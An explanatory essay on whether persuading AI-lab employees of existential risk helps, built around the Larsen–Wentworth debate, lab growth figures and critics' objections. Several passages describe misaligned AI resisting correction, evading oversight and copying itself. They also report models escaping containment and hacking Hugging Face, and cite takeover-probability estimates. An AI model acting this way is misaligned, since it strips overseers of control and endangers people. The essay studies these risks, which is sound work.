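# Does making AI lab employees more worried about existential risk do good?

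## Frontier labs, existential risk and where the question came from

Some people who fear that advanced AI could end humanity try to make employees of AI companies share that fear. They give talks, organise retreats, write papers for engineers and seek out private conversations, hoping that more worried employees will lead a company to make decisions more carefully. Even among people who have this fear, there is disagreement about whether these efforts do any good.

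Frontier labs are companies that train the most capable AI models. Three dominate the dispute: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. OpenAI and Anthropic are separate companies, while Google DeepMind is a unit of Google. Google bought the London company DeepMind in 2014 and, according to NDTV's *Google Names Nobel Laurate Demis Hassabis To New AI Role*, merged it with its American research group, Google Brain, in 2023. The unit has had no chief executive of its own since August 2026. According to Nolan (2026), *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, co-founder Demis Hassabis then became chairman, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and answers directly to Google's chief executive.

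Most employees at a frontier lab are ordinary staff, meaning they do not themselves make the company's main decisions on training, release or safety. Few are decision-makers, the people who in practice settle a given decision. Palazzolo's organisation chart *OpenAI* (2026) lists a little over 30 people with power at a company of roughly 4,500, and Woo's *Google DeepMind* (2025) counts 24 people running a unit of 5,600. Job titles are an unreliable guide to who decides. Palazzolo notes that Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder and one of its key players, spends most of his time writing code. At Anthropic, the seven founders jointly own a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. These sources do not establish who decides narrower technical matters, such as whether a particular training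 run continues.

### Existential risk from AI

Existential risk, or x-risk, is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. The term also covers a world where people survive but never regain control over what happens to them.

Researchers who take the risk seriously reason roughly as follows. The labs are trying to build systems that outperform people at most kinds of mental work. Developers train such a system by rewarding behaviour that looks right, rather than writing its goals in directly, so it can behave well in training while having learned a goal other than the one they meant. Nobody yet has a reliable method for alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. A capable system with the wrong goal would have reason to resist correction, because it could not pursue that goal once its operators had switched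 it off. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, such a system could evade oversight, copy itself, attack infrastructure or develop biological weapons. People could also use a perfectly obedient system for the same ends. And if AI systems take over the work of improving AI, each generation could arrive before anyone has understood the last.

Some evidence now supports parts of this argument. Mint reported that when Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, the first of the 88 risk factors in its prospectus was that its models had already behaved in unintended and misaligned ways. The company also told investors that using AI in its own research might push capabilities ahead of safety work, according to the news report *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi complained that the company mentioned existential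 risk only briefly and played it down.

Nobody can calculate how likely the worst outcome is. Axios collected estimates ranging from 99.99%, given by the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to the view of Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic, that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's founders, has offered 10% to 20% while calling all such numbers "a wild guess". The figures are not strictly comparable, since some people use "doom" to mean extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation.

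### Expected value, sign and opportunity cost

Someone can accept all of this and still doubt that talking to lab employees is worthwhile. An everyday example helps separate the possible doubts.

Suppose a café owner is thinking of spending a free Saturday morning handing out leaflets. She guesses that they have a 30% chance of bringing in £200 of extra profit, a 60% chance of making no difference, and a 10% chance of getting her a £300 fine from the council for litter. The expected value of the morning is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability: 0.3 × £200 + 0.6 × £0 − 0.1 × £300 = £30. The sign is whether that sum is positive (net good) or negative (net harm). Here it is positive, but a modest error in her guesses could make it negative. If the chance of a fine is really 25%, and the chance of no difference 45%, the expected value is £60 − £75 = −£15, and she would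 do better not to hand out the leaflets.

Now suppose she could instead spend the morning visiting the manager of the office next door, who orders lunch for the whole staff, and has a 20% chance of winning a contract worth £500. The visit has an expected value of £100. This is the opportunity cost of leafleting, meaning the value of the best other use of the same effort. On her original guesses, leafleting would be a mistake because it would do her some good, but less than the visit.

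In the dispute about lab employees, the leaflets correspond to general outreach, which tries to raise concern among a lab's staff at large, and the visit next door corresponds to targeted outreach, which tries to bring a named decision-maker to a particular decision. Someone who thinks the fine is likely is arguing about whether the leaflets do more good than harm. Someone who points to the office manager is arguing about opportunity cost, and may agree that the leaflets do a little good.

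### What "more concerned" can mean

The aim of the outreach is itself ambiguous, because an employee can become "more concerned" in at least four ways.

One way to be worried about existential risk is to believe that the risk is real. An engineer who agrees in a survey that AI might cause human extinction holds at least this belief. They can hold it without giving anything up, and it may rest on little more than the opinion of colleagues they respect.

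Understanding the arguments is more demanding. An employee who understands them can explain why a system that passes its safety tests might still be dangerous, and so can notice when a test proves very little. But a person can understand the whole case for alarm and still not believe it, because they reject one of its steps.

Wanting the company to act also involves a view about what it should do, and fear alone does not determine that view. One frightened employee may want the company to delay a release, while another who is equally frightened may want it to hurry so that a less careful rival does not get there first.

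The last is willingness to act oneself and accept the personal consequences, whether by delaying a launch, contradicting a superior, refusing a task, signing a public letter or resigning. Many people want their employer to behave differently but never do any of these things.

These distinctions matter when interpreting evidence. Surveys mostly measure belief, while long interviews can test understanding. Signing a petition shows that someone wants action and is perhaps somewhat willing to take it. An outreach campaign that changed only survey answers would have succeeded by one measure, but it might not have changed any decisions.

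### The origin of the question

In November 2022 Thomas Larsen, Akash Wasil and Olivia Jimenez published a post on LessWrong, a web forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk. Until a few months earlier, they had encouraged nearly every technically skilled person they met to work on alignment. In the post, they urged many of those people to work instead on "buying time", which means delaying dangerous AI so that safety research can catch up. They estimated that about 20% of alignment researchers were doing such work and wanted 40% to 60% to do it.

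They argued that a researcher who delays dangerous AI by a year gives everyone working on alignment an extra year, including the few best people, who they thought might be more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median researcher. A middling researcher could therefore achieve more by gaining time for the best researchers than by doing alignment research. They thought a year gained late would be worth most, because the field would be larger by then and might have powerful AI assistants.

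Larsen and colleagues argued that when very powerful AI arrives depends largely on how worried the labs' leaders and researchers are and whether they have workable measures to adopt. Given both concern and workable measures, they expected the labs to do less capabilities research (work that makes AI systems more powerful rather than safer), publish fewer of their advances, make agreements with one another and hesitate before releasing a system. Besides conversation, they proposed tests that would reveal dangerous behaviour in a model before its release, and experiments that would make theoretical worries concrete, such as Lauro Langosco's work showing that an AI agent can appear to learn one goal while actually learning another.

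They warned that many of these efforts carried serious downside risks and would work only if people carried them out extremely well, and that outsiders who arrived at a lab to proselytise would probably fail. In making the proposal, they also assumed that AI matching human abilities across the board was 5 to 15 years away and that alignment was hard enough for existing approaches to fail.

The post referred to "leaders and researchers" together, without saying whose concern mattered. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, pressed Larsen on this point in a discussion that Wasil moderated and published as a transcript on 9 January 2023. Larsen expected that more concern among typical employees would improve a lab's reasoning and therefore its decisions. Wentworth thought such outreach might do some good, but little compared with approaching the specific people who make specific decisions.

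Larsen had the impression that OpenAI employed about a hundred people, with only a few steps between an ordinary engineer and the leadership. Wentworth conceded that with so few people it made sense simply to talk to all of them.

### How large the labs were, and are

The impression was too low by a factor of nearly four. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put its staff at 375 in January 2023, the month of the transcript, according to the Observer. The company had passed a hundred well before then. One of its engineering managers told The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software developers, that it had around 150 people in October 2020. Larsen's picture fitted Anthropic much better, which began 2023 with 85 employees, according to the technology news site The Information. It did not fit DeepMind, which had more than 1,500 employees in 2022, before the merger with Google Brain. That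 is the only figure for the year, and it comes from SignHouse's *DeepMind Revenue and Growth Statistics (2024)* (2024), a compilation of uncertain quality.

The recent figures also vary in reliability. Anthropic's is the most reliable because the company reported it to the US securities regulator, in a filing described in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. In March, Fortune (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that gave the same total for OpenAI as Palazzolo's July chart, along with a plan to reach about 8,000. Google does not appear to publish a number for its AI unit. Woo's count dates from September 2025, and the data firm TrueUp offers a rougher estimate for 2026.

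| Lab | Around the time of the debate | Most recent | Growth | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 375 (January 2023) | about 4,500 (July 2026) | 12-fold | Observer; Palazzolo |
| Anthropic | 85 (start of 2023) | 5,300 (September 2026) | 62-fold | The Information; IBTimes UK |
| Google DeepMind | 1,567 (2022, before the merger) | 5,600 (September 2025); perhaps 7,000 (2026) | about 4-fold, partly through the merger | SignHouse; Woo; TrueUp |

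Sales and support staff account for only part of this growth. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reported an analysis by the firm Zeki Data of research and advanced-engineering staff. This group excludes managers and executives, so it is close to the ordinary technical employees whom outreach usually targets. Since 2022 it has grown by roughly 97% a year at OpenAI, 152% at Anthropic and 27% at Google DeepMind. Zeki counted 20,900 of these staff across ten companies, which may be an undercount because the firm relied on public information.

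In January 2023, one person working full time could have spent an hour with everyone at OpenAI in under ten weeks. Doing the same today would take more than two years at OpenAI alone, and new people would keep arriving. Even if nobody had left, the staff of early 2023 would make up about 8% of OpenAI today and less than 2% of Anthropic, so conversations held then would have reached few of the current employees.

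## The case for reaching all staff, and the reply that it achieves little

Larsen's case for general outreach is that better thinking among ordinary employees leads to better reasoning across the company, which leads to better decisions. He thought this whole process had high expected value.

Larsen sometimes spoke only of employees becoming "more concerned", but the first link requires them to understand the arguments, since an employee who is only frightened has little of use to tell colleagues. In *Ways to buy time*, a follow-up to their original post, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez described the outreach they had in mind. People who knew both machine learning and the alignment arguments well would talk to lab researchers one at a time, find the points their disagreement depended on, and discuss those. People without technical training could arrange the meetings.

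### Why Larsen expected good thinking to spread

Larsen relied partly on his picture of OpenAI as a small company with few layers of management. He also guessed that its staff already talked a lot about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human abilities in all areas. In such a company, a good argument given to one engineer would soon reach others, including someone in charge.

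His other reason was that outsiders cannot know which decisions will matter. He expected the important ones to include how to design models and how large to make them, whether to cooperate with other labs when AGI is close, when to start using a new system inside the company, and when to release it. But he could not say what the right choice would be in a situation nobody had yet imagined, and he expected the critical events to happen mostly inside the labs, where he would have no access. The only thing he wanted OpenAI to do immediately was stop publishing capabilities research. For everything else, he thought it best to prepare the people who would be there at the time. Because so many things could go wrong, he also wanted everyone at the company to be alert and to care how things turned out.

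### The employee who stops a training run

Wasil asked Larsen for a hypothetical case in which a particular person faced a particular decision and an average employee's concern about existential risk helped.

In Larsen's story, OpenAI and DeepMind are racing to build AGI. A low-level OpenAI employee who tests models during training realises that one model's intelligence is shooting far past the human level, much as AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, became far better than any human player in under a day. The employee stops the run and shows OpenAI's leaders the graph of intelligence against time. They immediately warn DeepMind that models of the current size are close to becoming extremely dangerous, and both companies stop building larger ones. Larsen guessed that if the two cooperated, they would be about six months ahead of everyone else. They spend those months using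 AI systems of roughly human ability to solve alignment, and then release a safe superintelligence.

For this to happen, all of the following must be true:

- The tests measure something that tracks danger, and they give a clear result while there is still time to stop.
- A person sees the result promptly and understands it. Outreach makes a difference only if the same person would otherwise have missed the danger or let the run continue.
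- That person has the power to stop the run, or is willing to stop it without permission.
- The leaders take the graph seriously, even though stopping may cost them the race.
- The rival company believes the warning and stops too.
- Nobody else catches up before the two companies have solved alignment.

Larsen offered the story only as an illustration, and Wasil had already said that any story this specific was unlikely to come true. A similar one, with a different danger and employee, might happen instead. But half of the conditions concern the leaders, the rival and the other developers, and outreach to ordinary OpenAI staff would affect them only indirectly.

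The employee in the story is also far from average. Someone who runs the tests during training and can halt a run is one of the few people who in practice decide whether it continues. Anyone who wanted the story to come true would do better to identify and talk to the people who run those tests than to address the whole staff.

### "Which specific people, which specific decisions"

Wentworth thought it plausible, though he was unsure, that making random lab employees more concerned had positive expected value, but he found it implausible that the value was high. He worried that it could be negative, and mentioned Elon Musk's part in founding OpenAI as a warning, but he did not claim that general outreach was harmful. When Larsen asked how outreach to typical employees could do net harm, Wentworth answered that this was the wrong question. His main claim was that such outreach achieves relatively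 little per unit of effort.

Wentworth preferred to start by asking which specific people should take which actions. Suppose a start-up makes software for hospitals. It could buy Google ads and banner ads in medical industry magazines, but many people would see them and few could act on them. Wentworth would instead list the hospitals, look through each one's staff page for the person who probably decides whether to buy, and phone that person or find them at a conference.

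At a lab, the equivalent is to pick a decision, such as whether to publish a new technique, find out who actually makes it, and take that person through the reasoning until they see why it should go a certain way. Vague agreement that AI might be dangerous would not be enough. Wentworth thought 80% of the value lay in identifying the people and the decisions and then making contact. Larsen fully agreed with the point, though neither man offered evidence for the figure.

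Looking for the right people can also change the plan. Wentworth warned that outsiders often assume a company's official leaders control every key decision, when in practice a fairly small group of employees usually does. Someone who tries to identify that group may discover that they have been courting the wrong people, or that a different decision matters more. Giving general talks provides no particular reason to find this out.

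Wentworth had mixed views on Larsen's claim that outsiders cannot foresee the important decisions. He agreed that improving judgement across a whole company would be valuable if anyone could do it, but thought it extremely hard even for the person in charge. He also imagined an organiser who wants to help people think better about existential risk but does not know which people or which decisions to focus on, and hopes the recruits will think of something. The recruits may not know either, or may have jobs in which they can do nothing about the risk.

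### The epsilon fallacy

Larsen replied that good decisions by the key people are so tremendously important that even an indirect way of influencing them, with much lost along the way, is still pretty good. Wentworth answered with what he calls the epsilon fallacy, after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for a very small quantity. It comes in three forms:

- Sign(epsilon): this tiny change was an improvement, so it was worth making.
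- Integral(epsilon): a hundred more changes like this one will add up to a major improvement.
- Infinity × epsilon: the problem is so large that even a tiny change is worth a lot.

Wentworth set out the idea in an earlier essay, *The epsilon fallacy*. In his example, novice programmers try to speed up a program that takes 100 seconds to run. They start at the top and make the first step ten times faster, which cuts the total to 99.7 seconds. They can truthfully defend this work in any of the three ways. But if the second step takes 95 of the 100 seconds, perfecting everything else can save at most five seconds, while doubling the speed of the second step saves 47.5. They should have timed each step before changing anything.

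An advocate of general outreach might say that each convinced engineer is a gain, that enough of them would transform a lab, or that extinction would be so terrible that any reduction in its probability justifies the effort. All three defences could be true, but they ignore whether the same effort would do more good elsewhere. Larsen's own reply was close to the third, and he admitted that he was probably making mistakes of this kind.

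Wentworth allowed for exceptions. Many genes each add slightly to a person's height, so someone designing a very tall person would have to make many small changes. But he thought most problems were more like the slow program, and cited the 80/20 rule, which says that about 20% of causes often account for 80% of an effect. Lab decisions may be of both kinds. One or two people probably decide whether a paper is published, but nearly everyone may have a little influence on how readily a company listens to bad news.

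A footnote to the essay further supports Larsen's argument. Wentworth wrote that when people are bad at predicting which approach will succeed, it makes sense to invest a little in many of them, as venture capitalists do. Larsen was saying that outsiders are bad at predicting a lab's future decisions. Wentworth added that people who make this argument often end up working on the same things as everyone else.

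Wentworth's main real-world example shows how hard it can be to judge what matters most. He wrote that practically all of the past decade's fall in US carbon emissions from electricity had come from replacing coal with natural gas. A reader checked government figures and found that shifts between fossil fuels accounted for only about half of the fall. Wentworth accepted that a couple of his statements were wrong but stood by the general rule. Another reader pointed out that gas emits half as much carbon as coal, so the switch could at most halve emissions.

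Targeted outreach has similar limits, because a lab has only so many decision-makers and another conversation with one who already knows the arguments will probably achieve less than the first. Decision-makers are also harder to reach. One reader of the Larsen–Wentworth transcript observed that they are in greater demand and more wary of manipulation, and that talking to ordinary researchers is good practice for talking to them. The same reader cared more about people's fundamental aims than about any single decision, and would have traded five project managers who were each willing to delay some publications for one who truly understood how hard alignment is.

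The best alternative may be alignment research rather than another kind of outreach. Commenting on the 2022 post *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time*, a reader called Linch recalled an estimate of about 300 alignment researchers and guessed that 30,000 people were working to advance AI capabilities. Naively, slowing a group a hundred times larger than one's own is a hundred times less efficient than adding to one's own group's work, so a researcher would do more good by switching only if they were more than a hundred times better at buying time than at research.

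Linch's calculation treats everyone in capabilities research as equally important. That assumption roughly fits general outreach, but the calculation is a much weaker objection to reaching the few people who settle a decision. Larsen and colleagues had roughly estimated that each hour an alignment researcher spent buying time gained 1.5 to 5 quality-adjusted hours of research. That estimate covered buying time in general, including technical work, and they were already revising it.

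### What each side conceded

Larsen strongly agreed that approaching specific people about specific decisions achieves much more per unit of effort. Wentworth granted that one could simply talk to all of a hundred people. He also came to see that Larsen had a broader aim than influencing a few particular decisions, and restated it as turning a lab into a generally competent organisation that would think sanely about existential risk and act to reduce it. He agreed that most employees at every level would probably need to understand the issue for that to happen. Larsen accepted the restatement and acknowledged that the original post had not put it that way.

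This concession gives general outreach only limited support. A competent lab may need informed staff at every level, but having them may not be enough to make it competent, and Wentworth thought that organisations of more than about a hundred people almost never become competent in this sense. He would still have started with the specific people who make specific decisions, to gain much of the value early while working towards the larger aim.

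Larsen doubted that a lab needed to overhaul its culture. He said employees might go on chasing whatever the company rewarded, but if they all knew, and knew that their colleagues knew, that training too large a model would kill everyone, each would have a personal reason to prevent it. The same might be true of leaking a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He called this opinion uninformed and said he held it very loosely.

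The proposal depends on nearly all staff being nearly certain of disaster. An engineer who puts the chance of disaster at 10%, and who expects a rival to train the same model next month, has a much weaker reason to object. Persuading a few dozen colleagues that the risk is real would not create the shared knowledge Larsen described.

### The argument at 2026 headcounts

OpenAI now has about 45 times as many employees as Larsen supposed, but this has not weakened every part of his argument equally.

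The number of steps between employees and the leadership has probably grown very little. If every manager supervised eight people, three levels below the chief executive would hold 584 employees and four levels would hold 4,680. On that assumption, OpenAI's growth from 375 people in January 2023 to about 4,500 added only one step. The time a chief executive can give each employee has changed much more, falling to about a twelfth of what it was.

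It is harder to tell whether good ideas still spread. *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) is an account by an engineer who joined the company when it had just over 1,000 people and left about a year later, when it had more than 3,000. Much of it supports Larsen. According to the engineer, good ideas could come from anyone, the best ones tended to win, and senior executives regularly joined discussions on Slack, the company's main messaging service. Small groups started projects without asking permission, and the team planning to do a piece of work usually made the decisions about it.

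But the engineer also wrote that everything breaks when a company grows that fast, including internal communication and reporting lines. OpenAI was secretive. It had separate Slack workspaces with different permissions, and the press sometimes reported news before the company announced it internally. Many people worked on safety, but from what the engineer saw, they focused more on practical risks such as abuse, self-harm and bioweapons than on AI systems that seek power or rapidly improve themselves. The engineer helped build Codex, a coding product, and most of the successful ideas in the account were for making something. An argument for not making something may spread less easily, because a small team cannot act on it alone.

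If teams do settle many matters themselves, more people make decisions than an organisation chart shows, so talking to engineers looks more worthwhile. An outsider would still have to find out which team controls a given decision.

The important people at the top of the companies are easy to name. Palazzolo's chart of OpenAI shows about one person with power for every 150 employees, so talking to its staff at random would rarely reach one of them. At Anthropic, any four of the seven founders can decide an ordinary shareholder issue, according to Mint.

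Anthropic's employees have a formal say in some matters. They can hold special voting shares, largely in proportion to the ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. Zvi reads the company's filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses most of the board. Concern among the staff could therefore matter in a dispute with the trust, provided the founders were on the same side.

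Hiring also dilutes the effect of past conversations. Anthropic's headcount grew by about 170% in the year to September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, so at least 60% of its staff had been there for less than a year.

Larsen's claim that outsiders cannot foresee the important decisions has held up best, and the halted training run shows why. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Anthropic increasingly uses its model Claude to run experiments and automate evaluations and safety audits, while engineers spend more of their time directing and reviewing its work. An AI system might therefore process the alarming results first, and the employee might see only a summary. Much would then depend on whoever had decided which results should go to a human immediately, and few outsiders in 2023 would have thought to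 look for that person.

The labs' growth, though, strengthens Wentworth's argument about value per hour. Reaching everyone at a lab takes far more time than it did, while a few dozen people still hold much of the power. Larsen has since worked on proposals aimed at a much wider audience. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists him as one of six people who wrote a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by forcing the labs to be more transparent. Semafor reported that the plan calls for the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause in frontier research. The plan would not leave restraint to the companies alone, though this does not mean that Larsen has given up on their employees.

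### Influence without persuading the leaders

Larsen and Wentworth mostly discussed how arguments might reach the people who make decisions. Concerned individuals may also affect a lab without persuading its leaders.

One way is through hiring. *Potential employees have a unique lever*, by an anonymous lab employee, advises people with job offers from a lab to ask for changes before accepting, such as a larger alignment team or an independent board, and to tell the recruiter if they turn an offer down because of safety. The employee had seen candidates win concessions and had heard recruiters say that such requests influence a lab's strategy, but described no particular case. The method works best when many candidates ask for the same few things, so the number of concerned people matters here, unlike in Wentworth's hospital example.

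Concerned employees could also reduce the risk through their own work. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025) imagined a company that is in a great hurry and unwilling to put much effort into safety. The company talks about AI risk in general terms but does not take seriously the possibility that its own models have the wrong goals, though ten of its employees do. Shlegeris, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought ten such people could substantially reduce the danger from the company's AI if they were really thoughtful. He wanted every major developer to have at least a few such employees.

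The ten would have little political capital. They would keep their jobs only if the company found it easier to leave them alone than to fire them, so their work would have to use few resources and cause colleagues almost no trouble. Shlegeris assumed that the company, like many start-ups, gives a lot of freedom to people who take initiative, and he sometimes imagined the group having 3% of the company's computing power. Sympathetic researchers elsewhere could help by developing methods for the ten to use.

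If he is right, general outreach could be useful even if it failed with nearly everyone. Ten people are one in 450 of OpenAI's staff, and they would not have to improve the reasoning of the rest.

Several readers thought he was too optimistic. One of them, Zac, wrote that safety-minded staff at a company like this have far less influence and far fewer resources than he assumed. Another, Rohin, argued that almost anything useful would disrupt other people's work. Rohin thought a very well-chosen group might achieve something, but that ten safety researchers picked at random probably would not. He also doubted that they would get 3% of the computing power. Ten people among a thousand researchers would be 1% of the staff, and he guessed they might get 0.3% of the power, because the company would value their work less than other research. He still thought they could do useful safety research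 with that.

Rohin added that information flows badly by default in any fast-moving organisation of more than a thousand people, and said he would bet that most OpenAI and Anthropic employees would agree. Another commenter feared that a company might come to see people who worry about misalignment as troublemakers and stop hiring them, or might move its most important project to a small trusted group. A defender of the essay conceded that some of the ten would need "serious hustle and political savvy", which is unusual among AI safety researchers.

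These objections reduce the likely benefit of having ten such people at a careless company, but they do not show that it is zero. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) ranked five scenarios by how much will there is to reduce the risk, and placed the small inside team second from the bottom. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 7% in the best scenario, which involves strong international cooperation, and at 75% in the worst, where a company makes almost no effort. These are personal estimates, and the gap between them reflects much more than the presence of ten employees.

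Shlegeris's argument also applies much less to some labs than to others. In the comments he excluded Anthropic, where he thought many people would already try to put reasonable safety measures in place, so one more would add far less. The objection about randomly picked researchers counts against general outreach in particular, because the people persuaded by a talk may have neither the skill nor the standing to do this work. An organiser who accepted his argument would look for labs where almost nobody would try to put such measures in place, and then for the employees there who could.

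## How more concern could make things worse

Wentworth's main complaint about general outreach was that it achieves little for the effort. Other critics argued that it does net harm. They described several ways this could happen, and rebutting one does not rebut the others.

### Bad arguments

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, doubted that enough people could do the outreach well. Replying to Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez's list of proposals, he said he had recently asked at least 19 people to make the case to him for AI risk or for working on alignment. Two gave arguments that he thought were not clearly flawed. One argued that AI risk was more than trivially likely, and the other only that it was a speculative worry worth investigating. Shah guessed that about 50 people in the world could do as well, or about 20 if they had to write the argument in advance and could not adjust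 it to his objections.

InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, seemed to do what its users wanted whenever it could, and many of the others also struggled to explain why a larger version would stop doing so. Another commenter had tried a similar experiment and found people misciting the machine-learning literature or presenting unusual results as settled science.

Shah feared that researchers persuaded by a flawed argument would misunderstand what could go wrong and then work on useless solutions. For example, people who conclude that AI is unreliable and shouldn't be used where the stakes are high might all agree to keep it away from nuclear weapons, but then ignore warnings about general-purpose models because nobody is using those in high-stakes settings. Shah also didn't expect the people persuaded to do much, since in his experience someone who says AI safety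 is good seldom acts on it. The remaining hope was that many false beliefs would happen to add up to pressure for caution, which he called a "mass delusion." He guessed that wide-scale outreach would do net harm, though he accepted that a few capable people could do it well.

Shah was the only judge in his test, and he did not say how he chose the 19. The test measured how well people argued but not what their listeners came to believe, so his inference that weak arguments lead to harmful beliefs rests on his own judgement.

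One commenter suggested that the people Shah tested had never practised. The commenter expected to fail the test too, but thought one to three months of practice would be enough to pass. Shah agreed that people could learn, but did not expect most of them to try.

Another commenter argued that a general sense that the risk is real has value, even if people hold it for poor reasons. Shah largely agreed. That sense makes a company more willing to accept the extra expense and delay of making a system safe. But the commenter conceded that the average attempt at direct outreach would probably be slightly harmful, so neither of them was defending outreach by untrained enthusiasts.

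Another suggestion, meant for the general public, was to use a simpler argument with fewer places to go wrong. The argument is that the labs are trying to build something smarter than people, that experts disagree about whether it would be safe, and that an unnecessary delay would do far less harm than extinction. Someone can accept this while knowing almost nothing about machine learning. But it would not help an engineer decide which test result to distrust, which is the kind of understanding Larsen wanted to spread.

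The question about InstructGPT has become easier to answer since 2022, because advocates can now point to models that did things their developers did not want. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped containment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). But Shah had also predicted that the most viral demonstrations of danger would drown out the most accurate ones, and there are signs of something similar. *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026) observed that some of the most extreme views of the risk had reached the wider public. Those views may be correct, but organisers cannot choose which version of an argument will spread.

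### Drawing people towards the technology

Outreach could backfire even if every argument were sound, because anyone who explains how dangerous AGI could be must also explain how powerful it would be. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued in the comments on the original post by Larsen and colleagues that most people who hear about the danger become more interested in helping to build AGI, because they want a say in how it is used. He thought they had misunderstood the problem, since the biggest risk was an accident, and the owners' intentions hardly matter if nobody can control the system.

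Habryka expected the same misunderstanding to affect whole groups. He thought that if advocates spread a vague concern about safety, people would start caring about who controls AI, split into rival camps and make worse decisions. He cited environmentalists as a precedent, blaming them for much of the resistance to nuclear power. He also predicted that laws demanding transparent AI would make AI less transparent, because lawmakers would not understand what they were regulating.

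Habryka thought that talented people who had joined the labs to gain influence had mostly helped build AGI faster and had very little success in changing the labs' direction. He also worried about how outreach affected the advocates themselves, since people seeking political power are tempted to exaggerate or lie. Alignment researchers had been distorting their arguments to fit the conventions of machine-learning papers, and some readers came away thinking that alignment meant teaching AI systems moral philosophy, or that OpenAI had already aligned its language models.

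Habryka called all this a quick rant, and he didn't name any employee who had entered the field because of a warning. Buying time was among the leading candidates for his own work, but he was terrified by the thought of 10,000 people attempting it, most of them without a detailed understanding of AI.

The commenter TW123 agreed that vague concern was not very useful but defended safety culture, the shared habits by which an organisation notices, reports and acts on danger. In a strong safety culture, people look out for new kinds of failure, distrust simple explanations, watch their systems closely for unexpected behaviour and adapt quickly to surprises. They also pass on information without waiting for official channels. TW123 thought that spreading these habits would be almost entirely good, because they do not give people a reason to fight over who controls AI or require a careful company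 to slow down while a careless one carries on.

Habryka answered that real safety culture was just "sanity". He argued that efforts to promote it would fail if the people making decisions could not follow a long argument, or if their incentives made it hard to consider a new one. He welcomed attempts to help researchers see the effects of their actions more clearly, even though clearer thinking might also make them better at building AGI. He feared that advocates would settle for allies who repeated their slogans and gave them resources. TW123 essentially agreed about the goal but thought resources were worth more than Habryka did.

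Safety culture and fear of extinction do not always go together. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic's technical staff had a greater sense of responsibility than staff he had met at other labs, but some people he talked to there expected the company to muddle through because it was better run than its rivals. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in 2026 and said that rules and laws would not be enough without a change of culture. Yet according to Mowshowitz, he is not especially worried about existential risk. TW123's reply is therefore a good defence of teaching people how to notice and report danger, but a weaker one of making them more afraid.

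### New competitors

Some people who become worried about AI respond by starting a company to build it. Elon Musk was one of the first prominent people to accept that AI posed an existential risk. In Wentworth's account, Musk decided that the problem was too little access to AGI and that the solution was to fund OpenAI, an advanced research lab founded in 2015 that would give its models away. Wentworth noted a fairly common view that founding OpenAI may have reduced humanity's chances of survival by more than all the alignment community's other efforts to raise awareness of AI risk had increased them.

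According to Alberto's *The Singularity Paradox*, people founded OpenAI to keep DeepMind from winning, Anthropic to keep OpenAI from winning, and Musk's later company xAI to keep Anthropic from winning. All of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI. Founders usually have several motives, so the real history is less tidy, but this reasoning is common. NDTV's *"AI Could Kill All Humans", Then Why Race To Build It* (2026) reports that each company doubts its rivals' judgement and assumes somebody will build the technology anyway, so it would rather get there first as the "responsible one". More fear gives people who think this way a reason to build AI faster.

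These cases show that someone can believe AI is dangerous and respond by building it, but not that the world would have been safer if Musk had never heard the argument. DeepMind already existed, and other companies might have made the same discoveries a little later. Some people who fear extinction think Anthropic has done more good than harm. The cases also cover only founders, so they leave out people who became worried but did not found a lab.

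The founders were not typical employees either. Musk had an enormous fortune, and few engineers could raise the money to train a frontier model. His example therefore counts at least as much against targeted outreach as against broad outreach. Wentworth's insistence on discussing a particular decision offers some protection, because someone who is convinced of the danger but has no decision to make may invent a plan of their own.

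Larsen agreed that convincing people of the risk could do harm as well as good. He preferred to approach people at the labs because the labs were already racing towards AGI, and it would be very useful if they slowed down or cooperated. However, Anthropic's founders came from such a lab. Alberto also mentioned Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who left OpenAI to found AI start-ups. Whatever their reasons for leaving, senior lab researchers are among the people best able to create another competitor.

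Governments could react the same way as founders. Wentworth mentioned a fear that drawing attention to AI would lead the United States to race to build AGI before China. That risk comes mainly from publicity, so it is smaller for private conversations inside a lab.

### Quitting and being replaced

Few worried employees will found a company, but any of them can resign, and the lab may replace them with people who are less worried. Suppose that 200 of a lab's 1,000 researchers are worried about existential risk. If 50 of them quit and the lab fills their jobs from a pool in which one person in ten is worried, the number of worried researchers falls from 200 to 155.

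Whether outreach has done harm depends on whether the 50 researchers who left were already worried before it began. If outreach had only recently made them worried, the number of worried researchers at the lab has barely changed, rising from 150 to 155. If they had been worried for years and outreach persuaded them to leave, the lab has 45 fewer worried researchers than it would otherwise have had. The danger is therefore greatest when advocates urge people who already share their fears to resign.

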